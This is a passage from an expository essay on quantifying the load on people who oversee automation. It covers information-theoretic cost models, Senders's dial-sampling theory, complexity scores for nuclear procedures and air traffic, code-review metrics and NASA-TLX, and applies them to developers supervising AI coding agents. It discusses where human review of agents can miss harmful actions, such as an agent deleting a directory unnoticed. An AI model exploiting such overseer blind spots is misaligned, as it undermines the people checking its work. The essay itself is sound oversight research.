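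p(reject | bad) = (8/112) / (8/112 + 13/112) = 8/21, or 38%.

When the action is harmless, rejecting has a weight of 1/14 × 2⁻¹ = 1/28 and approving has a weight of 13/14, which gives

p(reject | harmless) = (1/28) / (1/28 + 26/28) = 1/27, or 3.7%.

These average out to the rate we started from, since 0.1 × 8/21 + 0.9 × 1/27 = 1/14. The table shows the same calculation with two other penalties for a missed error.

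| Cost of approving a bad action | Bad actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Bits per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 points | 38% | 3.7% | 0.07 |
| 10 points | 99.6% | 11% | 0.27 |

The overseer has the same ability in all three rows. In the first, the best policy is to approve everything unread, because the overseer would lose 0.469 points per item by reaching certainty but loses only 0.1 on average to missed errors. This remains the best policy until the penalty for a missed error reaches about 2.5 points. So an overseer who approves everything isn't necessarily overloaded, and may just have too little reason to look.

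The numbers depend on how many points the model deducts for each bit of information, which I set at 1 for convenience. The model also assumes that the overseer knows how common and how serious errors are, so it doesn't help with an action that nobody anticipated. Luce's objection still applies too. The formula includes the value of each action but not how similar two situations look, so the model predicts that an overseer catches a well-disguised error as often as an equally serious obvious one.

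Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics under the name policy compression. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions. Someone short of capacity can save bits with a simpler policy, giving the most common answer more often than the situation warrants. In the middle row of the table, 62% of the bad actions get through, partly because approval is the usual answer, even though missing a bad action counts as three times as bad as a false alarm.

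People do seem to behave like this. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found across a set of tasks that participants favoured actions they took often and discarded some of the information about the situation. They favoured those actions more strongly when they had more to hold in memory. If overseers behave the same way, a heavier load will lead them to give their most common verdict more often, which with a reliable agent means more approvals.

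Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to response times. They assume that a choice takes longer the further it departs from habit:

RT(s) = RT₀ + m · D(s)

D(s) measures how much the choice probabilities in situation *s* differ from the overall ones, RT₀ is a fixed delay and *m* converts information into time. In one simulation, a learning program crossed a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off. As Wu and Sims increased the penalty for using information, the program's predicted response times fell across most of the grid but stayed long on the narrow path above the cliff. Programs with a higher penalty also lost less when the grid suddenly changed, though they ended up with lower scores. The simulation had no human participants, so this is only a prediction about people.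 If it holds for overseers, their bits per second will vary from one item to the next, and an average over a whole shift will hide the few decisions that took real thought.

### Is there a fixed budget?

Economists came to the same mathematics while studying how people use information about prices and markets. Their theory, rational inattention, goes back to Christopher Sims (not Wu's co-author of the same name). It starts from the premise that far more information is available than anyone can digest, so what people know depends largely on what they choose to attend to (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023, *Rational Inattention*). Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, applies a similar limit to how people judge what things are worth. In his theory, perceptions are as accurate as they can be on average, given the environment they are adapted to.

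An overseer's limit resembles a channel capacity only if it is a fixed number of bits, rather than the effort each bit takes. The difference matters when the stakes change. If overseers already used all of a fixed number of bits, multiplying every reward and penalty by ten would leave their verdicts the same. If each bit took effort instead, the same change would make looking more worthwhile, and their accuracy would rise.

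Schach and colleagues tested the theory by varying how long people had to plan a movement. Ten people held the handle of a robot arm and reached for one of four overlapping targets. They had 300 milliseconds to complete each movement, and either a strict or a more generous limit on how long they could take to start it. The targets were equally likely in some blocks and unequally likely in others, making six conditions with 500 trials each. People generally aimed less precisely when they had less time to plan, and they aimed more precisely at targets that came up often. Overall, their performance was close to the best the theory allows.

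The experiment compares each participant's performance with the best anyone could do using the same amount of information that the participant actually used. A person can score well on this measure whether that amount is small or large, so the result supports the idea that people use information sensibly but provides little evidence about whether the number of bits they can use is fixed.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) varied the incentives in a laboratory and found that people adjusted their attention when the rewards changed, broadly as rational inattention predicts. Models in which attention is fixed could not explain the results. Lam and Zénon similarly found that people following a moving target put in effort according to what they gain from it.

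But Dean and Neligh found that the results didn't fit a cost measured in Shannon's bits. Under that model, in a choice between two equally likely answers, each extra unit of reward should multiply the odds of being right by the same factor. Someone who is right 75% of the time for one euro has odds of 3 to 1, so two euros should give 9 to 1, or 90%, and three euros should give 27 to 1, or 96%. Dean and Neligh found more support for a broader family of models, in which the cost of information is still the expected fall in a person's uncertainty, but that uncertainty need not be measured by entropy.

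For a company that supervises AI agents, this makes any measured limit provisional. A test with low stakes would give a lower figure than the same test with high stakes, and neither figure would be the reviewers' capacity. The results are also hard to interpret. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the problem that ordinary records of choices don't separate what people want from what they perceive. A reviewer who approves a dangerous command may not have noticed the danger, or may have noticed it and not much cared. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were working on code that wasn't theirs, so their low refusal rate could reflect either. Repeating the experiment with the same commands and a real penalty for each miss would help separate the two explanations.

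## Can the load of watching many displays be calculated?

Pilots and plant operators were supervising automation long before AI agents existed, mostly by watching panels of dials. In 1964 the psychologist John Senders published a way to calculate how much of a person's time watching such a panel should take. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) set out the calculation in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* and tested it for NASA. The calculation is probably the most direct attempt to derive an overseer's load from information theory, and it has an advantage over bits per second because it expresses load as a share of the person's time.

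### From bandwidth to load

The calculation starts with how fast a reading can change. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency it contains, in hertz (cycles per second). According to the sampling theorem, someone who reads the signal 2W times a second can reconstruct its values between readings. An observer must therefore read a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz every second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz every ten seconds.

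The information in each look depends on how precisely the person has to read the dial. If A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the error the person can tolerate, each look yields log₂(A/E) bits. The dial's information rate is then

H = 2W · log₂(A / E) bits per second

Someone who has to read a pointer to within 10 units, when it typically swings by 40, gets 2 bits from each look. The information rate rises as the permitted error shrinks, from zero when the error can be as large as the swings, so that nobody needs to look, to infinity when no error is allowed. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, points out that following even a slow pointer can put a person under time pressure if the permitted error is small enough.

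Senders then assumed, following Hick and Hyman, that a look takes longer the more bits it has to yield:

D = K · log₂(A / E) + C

K is the time per bit, and C covers moving the eyes and the shortest possible look. Multiplying D by the number of looks per second gives the share of time that one dial takes up, and adding the shares gives the load of the whole panel:

Load = Σ 2W · D

Senders and colleagues put the average look at an aircraft-type instrument at about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. That allows 2.5 looks a second, so dials whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 hertz should occupy a person completely. The table applies this to a panel of four dials and then adds a fifth.

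| Bandwidth (hertz) | Looks per second | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 32% |
| **Four dials** | **1.5** | **60%** |
| 0.5 (the fifth dial) | 1.0 | 40% |
| **Five dials** | **2.5** | **100%** |

A designer could use the same sum to decide whether a panel has room for another instrument. The answer depends on precision as well as speed. Suppose K is 0.2 seconds per bit, which Senders and colleagues considered reasonable, and C is 0.1 seconds. A 0.4-second look then yields 1.5 bits. Halving the tolerable error adds one bit, and therefore 0.2 seconds, to every look. The first four dials would then take 90% of the person's time, and the fifth would no longer fit.

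With these values, watching all five dials at the original precision would take up all of a person's time, even though the person would take in only 3.75 bits per second, well below the 10 bits per second of an expert typist.

### What people's eyes did

In the first experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz for an hour a day over 30 days, and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 compared with the theory's prediction of 2.

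The fit was worse in the later experiments, which used six dials and five high-school students. In the first of these, Senders and colleagues averaged the results of only three students, because a dial had failed while they were recording one of the other two and the camera had run at the wrong speed for the other. The table compares those averages with the theory's predictions, which allow for two looks in a row at the same dial appearing on film as one long look.

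| Bandwidth (hertz) | Predicted visible looks per second | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The predictions were within about 15% for the three fastest dials, but the students looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to.

The student whose dial failed looked at its motionless pointer 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, and not at all in the tenth. The other five dials should have taken only 58% of her time, but she still made 2.2 looks a second, slightly more than her fully loaded classmates, because she spent the spare time on the working dials. Anyone judging her load by how often she looked would have thought she was at her limit.

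Half a century later, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second, compared with 12 for Senders's camera. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar when a pointer crossed its threshold. Their rates of looking correlated at 0.99 with those Senders reported. The slope was again about 0.6, which Eisma and colleagues compare with the theoretical 2. Part of this gap arises because they didn't count repeated looks at the same dial. Senders's own correction for this lowers the predicted slope to about 1.2, still twice what they found.

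A correlation of 0.99 means that people look more often at faster dials, in a very regular way. It doesn't mean that the load calculation is right. All these panels had bandwidths adding up to 1.2 hertz, or 96% of a person's time, so the experiments show how people divide their attention at one level of load. They don't show whether people cope below 100% and fail above it. By the calculation, the students in the replication had just enough time to keep up, but they caught only about half of the threshold crossings. (They had practised for 20 seconds. In Senders's first experiment, detection had kept improving for about 20 hours.)

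### Why people looked where they did

Eisma and colleagues also recorded what each pointer was doing at every moment, which Senders had been unable to do. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They were also drawn to fast-moving pointers, even on dials that were usually slow. Layout affected the slope, which was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 when they were at the corners.

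A moving pointer can draw a person's gaze only if they see it out of the corner of their eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested the effect of this cue with 33 students by hiding everything except a circle around the point where the student was looking. The slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of crossings caught fell from 47% to 31%. Much of the agreement with the sampling theorem therefore seems to come from movement catching the eye rather than from knowledge of each dial's bandwidth. Even with the other dials hidden, students shifted some attention towards the faster ones within each one-minute trial, so many hours of practice might have made a larger difference.

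A developer running three agents in three terminal tabs is in much the same position as the students who could see only one dial at a time, because nothing in the visible tab changes when an agent in another tab starts doing something strange.

### What the sum leaves out

The sampling theorem is about reconstructing a signal, but most overseers only need to know whether it has gone out of range. Senders and colleagues therefore worked out when a person should look again, given the last reading. If that reading was Y, the best guess after τ seconds is ρ(τ)·Y, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²), where σ is the signal's usual spread and ρ(τ) is its correlation with its own value τ seconds earlier. The person should look again when the chance that the signal is over the limit reaches some small value.

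Suppose a signal's correlation with its past fades as e^(−τ/10), with τ in seconds, its limit is two standard deviations above its average, and the overseer tolerates a 1% risk that it is over the limit. If the last reading was average, the overseer can wait 6.7 seconds before looking again. If it was halfway from the average to the limit, the overseer can wait only 1.3 seconds. The load a dial imposes therefore changes from moment to moment, even though its bandwidth stays the same.

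The theory assumes that the person remembers the last reading perfectly. By that theory, the slowest dial in the six-dial experiments needed a look only about every 17 seconds, but students returned to it sooner. Senders and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they were forgetting what they had seen. If so, a slow display takes up more time than its bandwidth implies, and a panel of many slow displays could overload someone who should be nearly idle according to the formula.

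The sum also treats every dial as independent. If two dials tend to move together, an observer who reads one learns something about the other, so the true load should be lower. Senders and colleagues tested this by giving one dial a signal that correlated at 0.9 with its neighbour's. For random signals of this kind, reading one dial gives about 1.2 bits of information about the other at that moment, which is most of what a look yielded in the example above. But the students spent only 7% less time on the pair than they would have spent on two independent dials of the faster kind. Four of the five seemed unaware that the dials were related. Senders and colleagues expected experienced pilots to do better, because pilots understand the physical causes that link an aircraft's instruments.

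Timing causes trouble in the other direction, because two dials can need attention at the same moment and one then has to wait. If demands arrive at random and each look takes 0.4 seconds, the average wait is 0.3 seconds at 60% load and 1.8 seconds at 90%, and grows without limit as the load approaches 100%. In practice, five dials would be one too many in the example.

### Stakes and effort

Senders's formula also gives the same load whether a dial shows cabin temperature or altitude. As Moray describes it, Thomas Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) instead assumes that a supervisor can predict a signal's course for a while after each observation and that every observation carries a penalty. There is then a best interval between observations, and the penalty for looking sooner would outweigh the benefit.

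A simple case shows how this changes the idea of load. Let each look cost *c*, and let the expected loss per second from outdated knowledge grow in proportion to the time since the last look, at a rate *k*. Looking every T seconds costs c/T + kT/2 per second on average, which is lowest when

T = √(2c / k)

If *c* is 1 point and *k* is 0.02, the best interval is 10 seconds. If the possible losses become four times as large, the best interval falls to 5 seconds. The dial then takes twice as much of the person's time, although its pointer moves exactly as before. Moray adds that working out the interval and noticing when it is over is a further task for the supervisor.

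The SEEV model by Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2003) describes where people look using four influences: salience, effort, expectancy and value. People are more likely to look at something that stands out, that they expect to change often, or that matters to their task, and less likely to look if it takes a large movement of the eyes or head. Value represents the stakes, and expectancy incorporates Senders's bandwidth. Researchers have applied the model to drivers, pilots and medical staff.

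These influences are hard to separate. In a study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Paul Fitts and colleagues (1950) measured an instrument's importance by how many times the pilots looked at it. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest, and nobody could check because Fitts had not recorded the readings. A more basic problem with using SEEV to measure load is that it only predicts how people divide their attention among displays. The shares add up to 100% whether there are three displays or thirty, so an employer can't use them to work out when there are too many.

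### Dials and logs

An AI agent's log has no fixed bandwidth. An agent can spend ten minutes reading files and then delete a directory in a second, and a reviewer who checks less often than the agent acts may not catch that in time. There is also no obvious equivalent of A/E, because a command isn't a quantity that a reviewer can read to within 10%.

A log keeps a record of events that a dial would lose if nobody saw the pointer cross its limit and come back. An overseer who looks late loses the chance to intervene but can still read what happened. However, the unread text piles up. One agent task can generate 3,200 words, which take about 13 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, however many sittings the developer spreads them over. Looking less often therefore saves almost no time except what the developer would spend remembering where things stood.

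Moray reports eye-movement data from radar operators. One of the things they watched, a board full of hard-to-read text, was closer to a log. The operators rarely looked at the board, but when they did, they were still looking at it a second later 69% of the time, compared with 40% for the symbol of a fighter aircraft. Moray notes that this creates a conflict, because operators can't watch the other sources while they read one.

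Senders's method of adding up the time each display demands carries over to agents better than the rest of his model. If each of three agents needs checking every five minutes and a check takes 90 seconds, the developer is busy 90% of the time and has little room for two agents needing help at once. Senders could, at least in principle, derive the frequency and length of checks from the dials, but for agents someone has to find out both, and the length of a check depends on how hard the decision is.

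## Can the difficulty of a decision be scored in advance?

The load calculation for three agents depends on how long each check takes, and a change to a live database takes longer to check than a corrected spelling. If the structure of a decision revealed how hard it was, an employer could estimate that time without observing anyone. A score calculated from that structure, before anyone performs the task, measures decision complexity. Engineers have tried to build such scores for air traffic, computer code and emergency procedures in nuclear power plants.

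### The entropy of a procedure

In an emergency, nuclear operators follow written steps that tell them to check a reading and then either act or go to another step, depending on the result. Park, Jung and colleagues (2000), in *Development of the Step Complexity Measure for Emergency Operating Procedures*, drew each step as a flowchart and measured the flowchart's entropy. Two boxes belong to the same class if they have the same number of incoming arrows and the same number of outgoing arrows. The share of boxes in each class replaces a message's probability in Shannon's formula.

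Two of their examples have seven boxes each, including two yes-or-no checks. In the first, the operator makes check *a*, does *b* or *c*, makes check *d*, does *e* or *f*, and finishes at *g*. In the second, the operator makes check *a*, then either does *b* and finishes at *g* or makes another check, *c*. After *c*, the operator does *d* or *e*, then *f*, and finishes at *g*.

| Arrows in | Arrows out | First procedure | Second procedure |
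|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | a | a |
| 1 | 1 | b, c, e, f | b, d, e |
| 1 | 2 | – | c |
| 2 | 2 | d | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | f |
| 2 | 0 | g | g |

The first procedure has three classes of one box and one class of four, so its entropy is

3 × (1/7) log₂ 7 + (4/7) log₂ (7/4) = 1.66 bits.

The second has four classes of one box and one class of three:

4 × (1/7) log₂ 7 + (3/7) log₂ (7/3) = 2.13 bits.

The first procedure scores lower because it repeats the same pattern, which should make it easier to understand. These bits have little to do with bits per second, though, because nobody is sending a message and the operator doesn't have to guess which class a box belongs to.

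On its own, this formula gives odd results for long checklists. A straight list of 5 boxes scores 1.37 bits and a straight list of 20 scores 0.57, because the longer list is more regular. Park and colleagues therefore added a measure of size, which puts two boxes in the same class only if they have the same neighbours. By that measure, the lists score 2.32 and 4.32 bits. They applied the same measure to a diagram of the readings and switches that the operator needs, and combined the three results:

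SC = √[(α·SIC)² + (β·SLC)² + (γ·SSC)²]

SC is the step complexity. SIC, SLC and SSC are the scores for information, logic and size, and α, β and γ are their weights, each initially one third. One real step, which tells operators how to decide whether to stop a set of cooling pumps, scored 3.66 for information, 2.73 for logic and 3.17 for size, giving a step complexity of 1.85.

Step complexity scores predicted the average time crews took on each step fairly well. Park and colleagues filmed five crews dealing with each of two simulated accidents. The scores explained 76% of the variation in average step times when a steam generator tube had burst, and 48% when the plant had lost its feedwater. They also explained 68% of the variation in 26 experienced operators' ratings of how demanding 25 steps were. *The step complexity measure* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2002) reports a larger set of recordings,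 in which the scores explained 72% of the variation in average times across 120 steps.

Even in the first experiment, steps with the same score could take very different times. Each of the first eight steps has the same score in both accidents, which suggests that crews were carrying out the same opening checks. The seventh step took 21 seconds on average after the burst tube and 60 seconds after the loss of feedwater. The fifth took 29 seconds after the burst tube and 15 after the loss of feedwater, so that accident didn't slow crews down on every step.

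The scores also can't be added up to give a person's load. The line that best fits the 120 steps is

time in seconds = 44.8 × SC − 44.6

so a step that scores 1 should take almost no time and a step that scores 2 should take 45 seconds. Two steps that score 1.5 should take 45 seconds between them, the same as a single step that scores 2. An employer would have to convert each score into seconds before adding, using a line fitted to the same kind of work.

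### More ingredients

A later score called TACOM, short for task complexity, also accounts for the knowledge and judgment a task requires. *Validation of TACOM Measure*, a chapter in a book on the score, acknowledges that a good match with average times is expected, because its developers used such times to set the weights. They couldn't test it against errors because trained operators made too few. So nobody knows whether a higher score means more errors get past an overseer.

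The chapter instead compares TACOM with workload ratings that 18 control-room supervisors gave to 23 tasks. TACOM scores explained 24% of the variation in the tasks' average ratings. That rose to 58% after the researchers dropped seven tasks because the supervisors' ratings of them were too inconsistent. One of the seven had the lowest TACOM score of all the tasks and the highest average workload rating. The supervisors' disagreement is a reason to distrust those seven averages, but it may also mean that the same task was hard for some supervisors and easy for others, which a score based on the task's structure can't capture.

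The score didn't transfer well to another plant either. During a burst tube at the plants where researchers developed TACOM, crews averaged 507 seconds (standard deviation 239) on a task that scored 5.39. In the same type of accident at the other plant, six crews averaged 97 seconds on a task that scored 5.44.

The developers deliberately left out some of the likely causes. *Significant Complexity Factors*, another chapter in the book, excludes experience and job training because a good procedure should work for a novice who knows the basics, but it includes the knowledge that an instruction demands. "Open all bypass valves" is shorter than two instructions that each name one valve, but the operator has to remember how many bypass valves there are. The extra effort therefore depends on whether the operator already knows the system, which the wording doesn't show.

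### Counting what an operator rules out

An overseer's one-bit verdict leaves out everything the overseer had to read and rule out first. Researchers in South Korea tried to count it. Kim and Seong (2002), in *A Quantitative Approach to Modeling the Information Processing of NPP Operators*, divide an operator's work into stages and calculate the information each one handles with a formula by the systems theorist Roger Conant:

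F = F_t + F_b + F_c + F_n

F_t is the information a stage passes on, F_b is the information it blocks as irrelevant, and F_c is the work of coordinating its parts. F_n is noise, meaning information the person generates without any input.

In one example, blocking 1 bit of irrelevant information immediately after reading it takes 2 bits of processing in total, while blocking 2 bits only after interpreting them takes 6.81 bits. This makes sense for code review, where following a false lead through four files takes more work than dismissing it at a glance.

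Kim and Seong set the noise to zero because they assume that operators don't create information independently of what they see. That assumption excludes a reviewer who jumps to an unsupported conclusion and then spends ten minutes on it.

*Investigation on applicability of information theory to prediction of operator performance* (2003) reports that diagnosis times rose in proportion to the calculated information in two experiments. Kim, Lee and Seong, in *Investigation of the Relation between Information Process Capacity and Workload*, then looked for a capacity limit in bits per second. Four people who had studied nuclear engineering diagnosed eight simulated faults, from a stopped pump (8.81 bits in 25 seconds) to a broken steam line (39.09 bits in 31 seconds), and rated their workload after each. Dividing the bits by the time allowed gives rates from 0.35 to 1.26 bits per second, although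 Kim and colleagues list the highest as 1.18.

Two people's ratings jumped between 0.60 and 0.66 bits per second, and a third person's jumped between 0.66 and 0.83. Kim and colleagues took these jumps to mark the limits of each person's capacity. There was no clear jump for the fourth person, who understood the display and the faults very well.

If the jumps mark a limit, it is less than a tenth of the typist's 10 bits per second, even counting information the operator reads and rejects. But the time allowed varied only from 20 to 31 seconds, so the faults with the highest rates were mostly the ones with the most information, and we can't tell from the experiment whether people struggled with the pace or with harder faults. A more basic problem is that the model assigned the same number of bits to everyone, including the person who showed no clear jump.

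### Aircraft in a sector

Air traffic controllers each look after a block of airspace called a sector. The United States limits the traffic in a sector with a threshold called the Monitor Alert Parameter, which is based only on the number of aircraft, much like a limit of three agents per developer. This number is easy to calculate in advance, but it doesn't fully reflect difficulty, since ten aircraft flying in parallel are less work than ten whose paths cross.

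Dynamic density is an attempt to improve on the count. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998) add measures of how complicated the traffic is, such as how many aircraft are changing course or altitude and how close together they are:

dynamic density = N + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

N is the number of aircraft, each *c* is one of these measures and each *w* is its weight. Weights fitted by regression predicted controllers' activity better than equal weights or weights based on people's judgment did.

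Fitted weights depend on the traffic and controllers used to fit them. They might not suit a sector where, for example, most aircraft are climbing out of an airport and controllers have a routine for handling them. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) concludes that there is no typical controller workload profile and that patterns probably differ between sectors, which is a reason to expect weights fitted in one sector to work badly in another. The Federal Aviation Administration nevertheless spent several years looking for a good general formula. Magyarits and Kopardekar (2003) describe how several organisations proposed versions of dynamic density, collected controllers' opinions and developed a "best" one from the results.

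A measure that describes current air traffic well is still of little use for planning if nobody can forecast it. Traffic managers want to know about an overload in time to reroute aircraft, so *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management* assessed how well each possible measure could be predicted up to two hours ahead. A coding agent's work is also hard to forecast, because its manager knows the task in advance but not which files the agent will change.

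Better weights for the factors in a task-load formula may not improve its predictions much. In *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload* (Sanderson, Mooij and Neal, 2007), 21 professional controllers worked three half-hour sessions in a simulator and rated their workload every two minutes. An existing formula explained 38% of the variation in the ratings. Fitting the same factors to the ratings as closely as possible raised this to only 40%.

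The controllers then watched recordings of their sessions and explained their ratings. Their accounts suggested that the traffic they expected affected their workload more than the traffic already on their radio frequency. They were working ahead, and a formula that describes only the present traffic misses this. (The result isn't directly comparable with the 72% for nuclear procedures. Park and colleagues averaged the times of several crews, which removes much of the difference between people.)

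Crutchfield and Rosenberg (2007) had more success with a different kind of measure. In *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, they compared several models of workload in two simulated traffic scenarios. The models that best matched experts' ratings counted the activities a controller performed, weighted by priority. This measure is closer to the actual work, but using it in advance requires predicting what the controller will choose to do.

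### When people change the task

The work a controller does for each aircraft depends on how much traffic there is. In *Variation of Operator's Strategies and Regulating Effects on Workload* (1971), the French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio found that approach controllers with few aircraft considered many details about each one and looked for the best route. As traffic grew, they considered fewer details and relied on standard routes.

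An air traffic controller might follow eight facts about each aircraft when handling 5, but only three about each when handling 15. Traffic would triple, but the total number of facts would rise only from 40 to 45, so the controller's workload might barely change, although each aircraft would get a less efficient route. For this reason, *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Loft, Sanderson and colleagues, 2007) bases its model for predicting workload on how operators choose strategies and manage their own workload.

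Written procedures leave crews less freedom, but crews still depart from them. For *Comparing the operators' behavior in conducting emergency operating procedures*, Park and Jung (2003) watched recordings of control-room supervisors directing 1,062 steps. The supervisors followed the procedures as written in 74% of cases. In the rest, they skipped actions they considered redundant or changed the order.

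| Step complexity | Times a crew carried out a step | Share not done as written |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.325 | 189 | 19.6% |
| 1.326–1.725 | 583 | 30.9% |
| 1.726–2.125 | 218 | 20.6% |
| Above 2.125 | 72 | 18.1% |

Park and Jung suggest that easy steps weren't worth shortening and that supervisors were reluctant to alter the hardest ones, but that they understood steps of moderate difficulty well enough to see what they could safely change. This explanation is plausible, although nobody seems to have asked the supervisors. When a supervisor rearranged a step, the crew was no longer following the flowchart that the researchers had scored.

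People can also use different strategies from the start. Kim and Seong (2003), in *Strategy-Based Evaluation of Information Aids for the Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants*, asked 24 graduate students to diagnose eight faults and gave them different kinds of help. Students who came up with possible causes and tested them were faster when the display listed likely faults and their symptoms. A list of alarms didn't speed them up, but it did help students who compared the readings with memorised sets of symptoms. None of the aids made a significant difference to students who recognised a familiar pattern or traced the fault through the plant. The difficulty of reading a display therefore depended partly on the student's strategy.

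An overload can go unnoticed when an overseer changes strategy. A developer with too many code changes to review may stop reading each line and check only that the tests pass. As the number of changes rises, the developer spends less time on each and may report about the same effort as before, but will miss errors that the tests don't cover.

### Reading code

Step complexity takes its entropy formula from software engineering. Park and colleagues justified borrowing it by comparing an operator who has to understand a procedure with a programmer who has to maintain someone else's code. A developer reviewing an agent's work is in the programmer's position, so one might expect the method to work best for that kind of review.

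Thomas McCabe's *A Complexity Measure* (1976) introduced the best-known measure of code complexity, which for a simple program is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Both of the seven-box procedures above score 3, although their entropies differ by almost half a bit. Programmers have since developed many other measures, based on features such as line length, the depth of nested loops and the words used in names and comments.

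Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 of these measures in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2021). They collected 444 evaluations from 63 developers, who read pieces of Java code, said whether they understood them and answered questions that tested their understanding. None of the measures captured how well the developers understood the code. Combining them helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use.

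The result is more encouraging if the aim is only to predict averages. Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data in 2018 and found small but statistically significant relationships between understanding and some features of the code. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), Marvin Muñoz Barón, Marvin Wyrich and Stefan Wagner combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier studies to test cognitive complexity, a score that rises more for nested decisions than for decisions in a row. Readers took longer to understand code with higher scores and found it harder, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. A manager could use such a score to plan reviewers' time, but not to tell which changes reviewers were likely to misunderstand.

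Scalabrino and colleagues' 121 measures also included the developers' programming experience, which did no better than the rest. Difficulty may still depend on what a person knows, because years of programming are a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular program. A new colleague with twenty years' experience may not know that one harmless-looking function charges customers' credit cards.

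Review time may be harder to predict when an agent wrote the code. A colleague who writes a change usually understands it and can explain it to the reviewer, but perhaps nobody on the team understands an agent's change, so the reviewer's own knowledge of the surrounding program matters more. Two changes of equal length and complexity could then take very different amounts of time to review, depending on how well the reviewer knows the part of the program each one affects.

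A company could still build a score for code review as Park and colleagues did for emergency procedures, by timing its own reviewers on a few hundred code changes and fitting the score to the results. The nuclear score worked as well as it did partly because trained crews followed fixed procedures in one simulator. A single team's review times might also be predictable on average, but the company would have to refit the score whenever the team, the program or the agent changed. It would also have to plant known errors in some of the code changes to find out whether reviewers miss more errors when the score is higher.

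## Do workload scales show when an operator is overloaded?

A code change has the same complexity score for every reviewer, even one who is struggling. To find out how the work affects a particular person, researchers have to measure that person through ratings, tests of spare attention or physiological signals. If workload is a single quantity, these methods should broadly agree, and people with high readings should make more mistakes.

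### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. It began in aviation, but Hart's 2006 review, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, covers 550 studies that used or discussed it, including studies of drivers, medical staff and people typing on mobile phones. A person rates six aspects of a task while doing it or straight afterwards. Each scale runs from 0 (low) to 100 (high), except performance, which runs from good to poor (Hertzum, 2021).

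People mean different things by workload, so each person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributes more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it. The table shows invented answers from a developer who spent an afternoon supervising three agents.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
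| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **1,010** |

The overall score is 1,010 / 15, or 67. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 53. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two methods. The unweighted average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers can seemingly use either.

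The weighting also limits how much any one scale can count. Anyone who chooses consistently gets weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their most important scale always counts for a third of the score. A developer who found the work mentally exhausting but otherwise fine can't give mental demand more weight than that.

*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether either method of combining the ratings makes sense. Suppose one job gets 20 for mental demand and 80 for effort, and another gets 45 for both. The first job has the higher average, 50 versus 45. But people may not space their ratings evenly. If a 45 stood for something closer to 60, the second job would be harder.

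*Design Matters* (2025) warns that the scale's layout and researchers' habit of rounding answers may also bias the result. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) suggests that some people read the performance scale backwards. If the developer above had done well and marked 90 instead of 10, the mistake would have added 11 points to the overall score.

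### Spare attention and bodily signals

A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves over. Someone in a driving simulator might hear a beep every four to eight seconds and have to press a button as fast as possible after each one. If the driving becomes more demanding, their reactions to the beep should slow down, even if their driving still looks fine. Reaction times have a true zero and equal steps, which ratings may lack.

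But slow responses can have several causes. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock give the example of a driver whose reaction times rise on bends. The researcher can't tell whether the bend takes more thought or the driver's hands are busy with the wheel. People also choose how much attention to give the beeps. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resources, so listening for a beep may interfere little with reading. A code reviewer could answer every beep promptly and still have no capacity to read a second agent's log.

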